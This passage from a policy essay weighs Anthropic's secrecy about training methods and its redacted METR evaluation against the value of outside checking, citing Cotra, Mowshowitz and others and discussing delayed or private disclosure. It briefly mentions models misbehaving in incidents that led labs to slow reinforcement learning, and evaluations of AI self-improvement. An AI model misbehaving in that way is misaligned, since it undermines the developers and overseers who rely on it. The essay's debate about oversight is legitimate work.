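But publishing a method can still save competitors months of work, and it reaches all of them at once. Cotra, though arguing for openness, lends this some support by noting that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from public papers, system cards and risk reports, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Cotra was writing about safety practices, but someone who reads a risk report for ideas on monitoring may pick up ideas on training too. So it is quite plausible that publishing methods or an analysis of what limits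 Anthropic's research would help competitors, but implausible that publishing the names of licensors would.

Anthropic is developing AI as fast as almost anyone, and in Mowshowitz's reading its business depends on going faster. If accelerating AI development is harmful, Anthropic's own acceleration must be harmful too, and its secrecy may do little except keep it ahead of competitors.

Its defenders can reply that it matters which developer is ahead. A careful developer with a lead can slow down to fix a problem without being overtaken, but loses that option if it gives its methods away. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

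However, a lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to use it up by slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow frontier development on its own, because it thinks a slowdown has to include the whole industry. That position may be sensible, but it weakens the case for protecting the lead. The argument that less careful developers would benefit is stronger, since it doesn't depend on what Anthropic does with its lead.

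**Is the harm worse than the loss of outside checking?** Cotra describes three things the public loses when details are withheld. Companies can't copy each other's safety practices. Scientists outside the industry can't contribute much to safety standards, although they gain less from speed than company employees do and might weigh it differently against safety. And if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the evaluator was tough or went easy on the company.

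Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, defended its secrecy about pretraining in a reply to *Asks for Anthropic*. He wrote that he had "never seen a compelling argument" that publishing such information is good for safety on balance. Stein-Perlman had no firm view on whether companies should publish the training compute and number of parameters of each model, though most of his peers wanted them to.

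Hatfield-Dodds had a reasonable case in 2024, but by 2026 state laws were using training compute as a threshold, which shows that information can become important for oversight after a company has got used to keeping it secret.

The evidence in METR's November assessment was important from the start because it concerned how soon AI might be able to improve itself. METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face shows how much more an evaluator can sometimes reveal. METR didn't share its prompts or code, but Cotra, who works at METR, thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as Cotra can. Cotra isn't a neutral judge, and an investigation of a single incident probably involves fewer training secrets. Still, METR made no such claim about its Anthropic assessment.

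Secrecy also makes some people trust Anthropic less. One commenter on *Asks for Anthropic* had often criticised the company and been told that things "wouldn't seem so bad" to someone who knew what was happening behind the scenes, but had no way to check this. Another said that such replies had made them lose faith in companies' promises and look to governments instead. Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, said that he has to find a public source for every claim he makes and routinely shows his comments to several colleagues before posting them. He guessed that most of his colleagues don't bother posting because it is "absolutely exhausting".

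The weakest premise is that a narrower measure would not be enough, because Anthropic already uses all three narrower measures elsewhere. It delays the details of software flaws, it summarised some of what it cut from its 2025 pilot report, and it briefed governments privately on its biology tests. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was also delaying some strategically important papers by six months.

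Confidential sharing has difficulties. Stein-Perlman suggested that Anthropic could share safety research privately with other developers, which would achieve most of the benefit while sacrificing little except a commercial advantage. But companies have tried to set up ways to share evidence privately, and Cotra says it is very difficult in practice. Hatfield-Dodds raised similar problems about auditors. Anthropic would have to decide which of dozens of organisations to admit, whether their security was good enough, and who controlled what they could say afterwards. These are good reasons to limit the number of readers, but not to exclude a legislature or a regulator.

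A delay is harder to argue against. Training methods go out of date, and a detail that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year or two. Anthropic could publish a hash of METR's full report now and the text later, as it does with software flaws. Anthropic might object that old methods would still help developers who are far behind, including careless ones. A more troubling objection is that a delayed report might come too late to be useful, because people need the evidence within a year if Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right.

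Late publication would still have some value, because readers could see whether METR had judged the evidence well and whether the redactions had protected anything. They would then know how far to trust the next redacted report.
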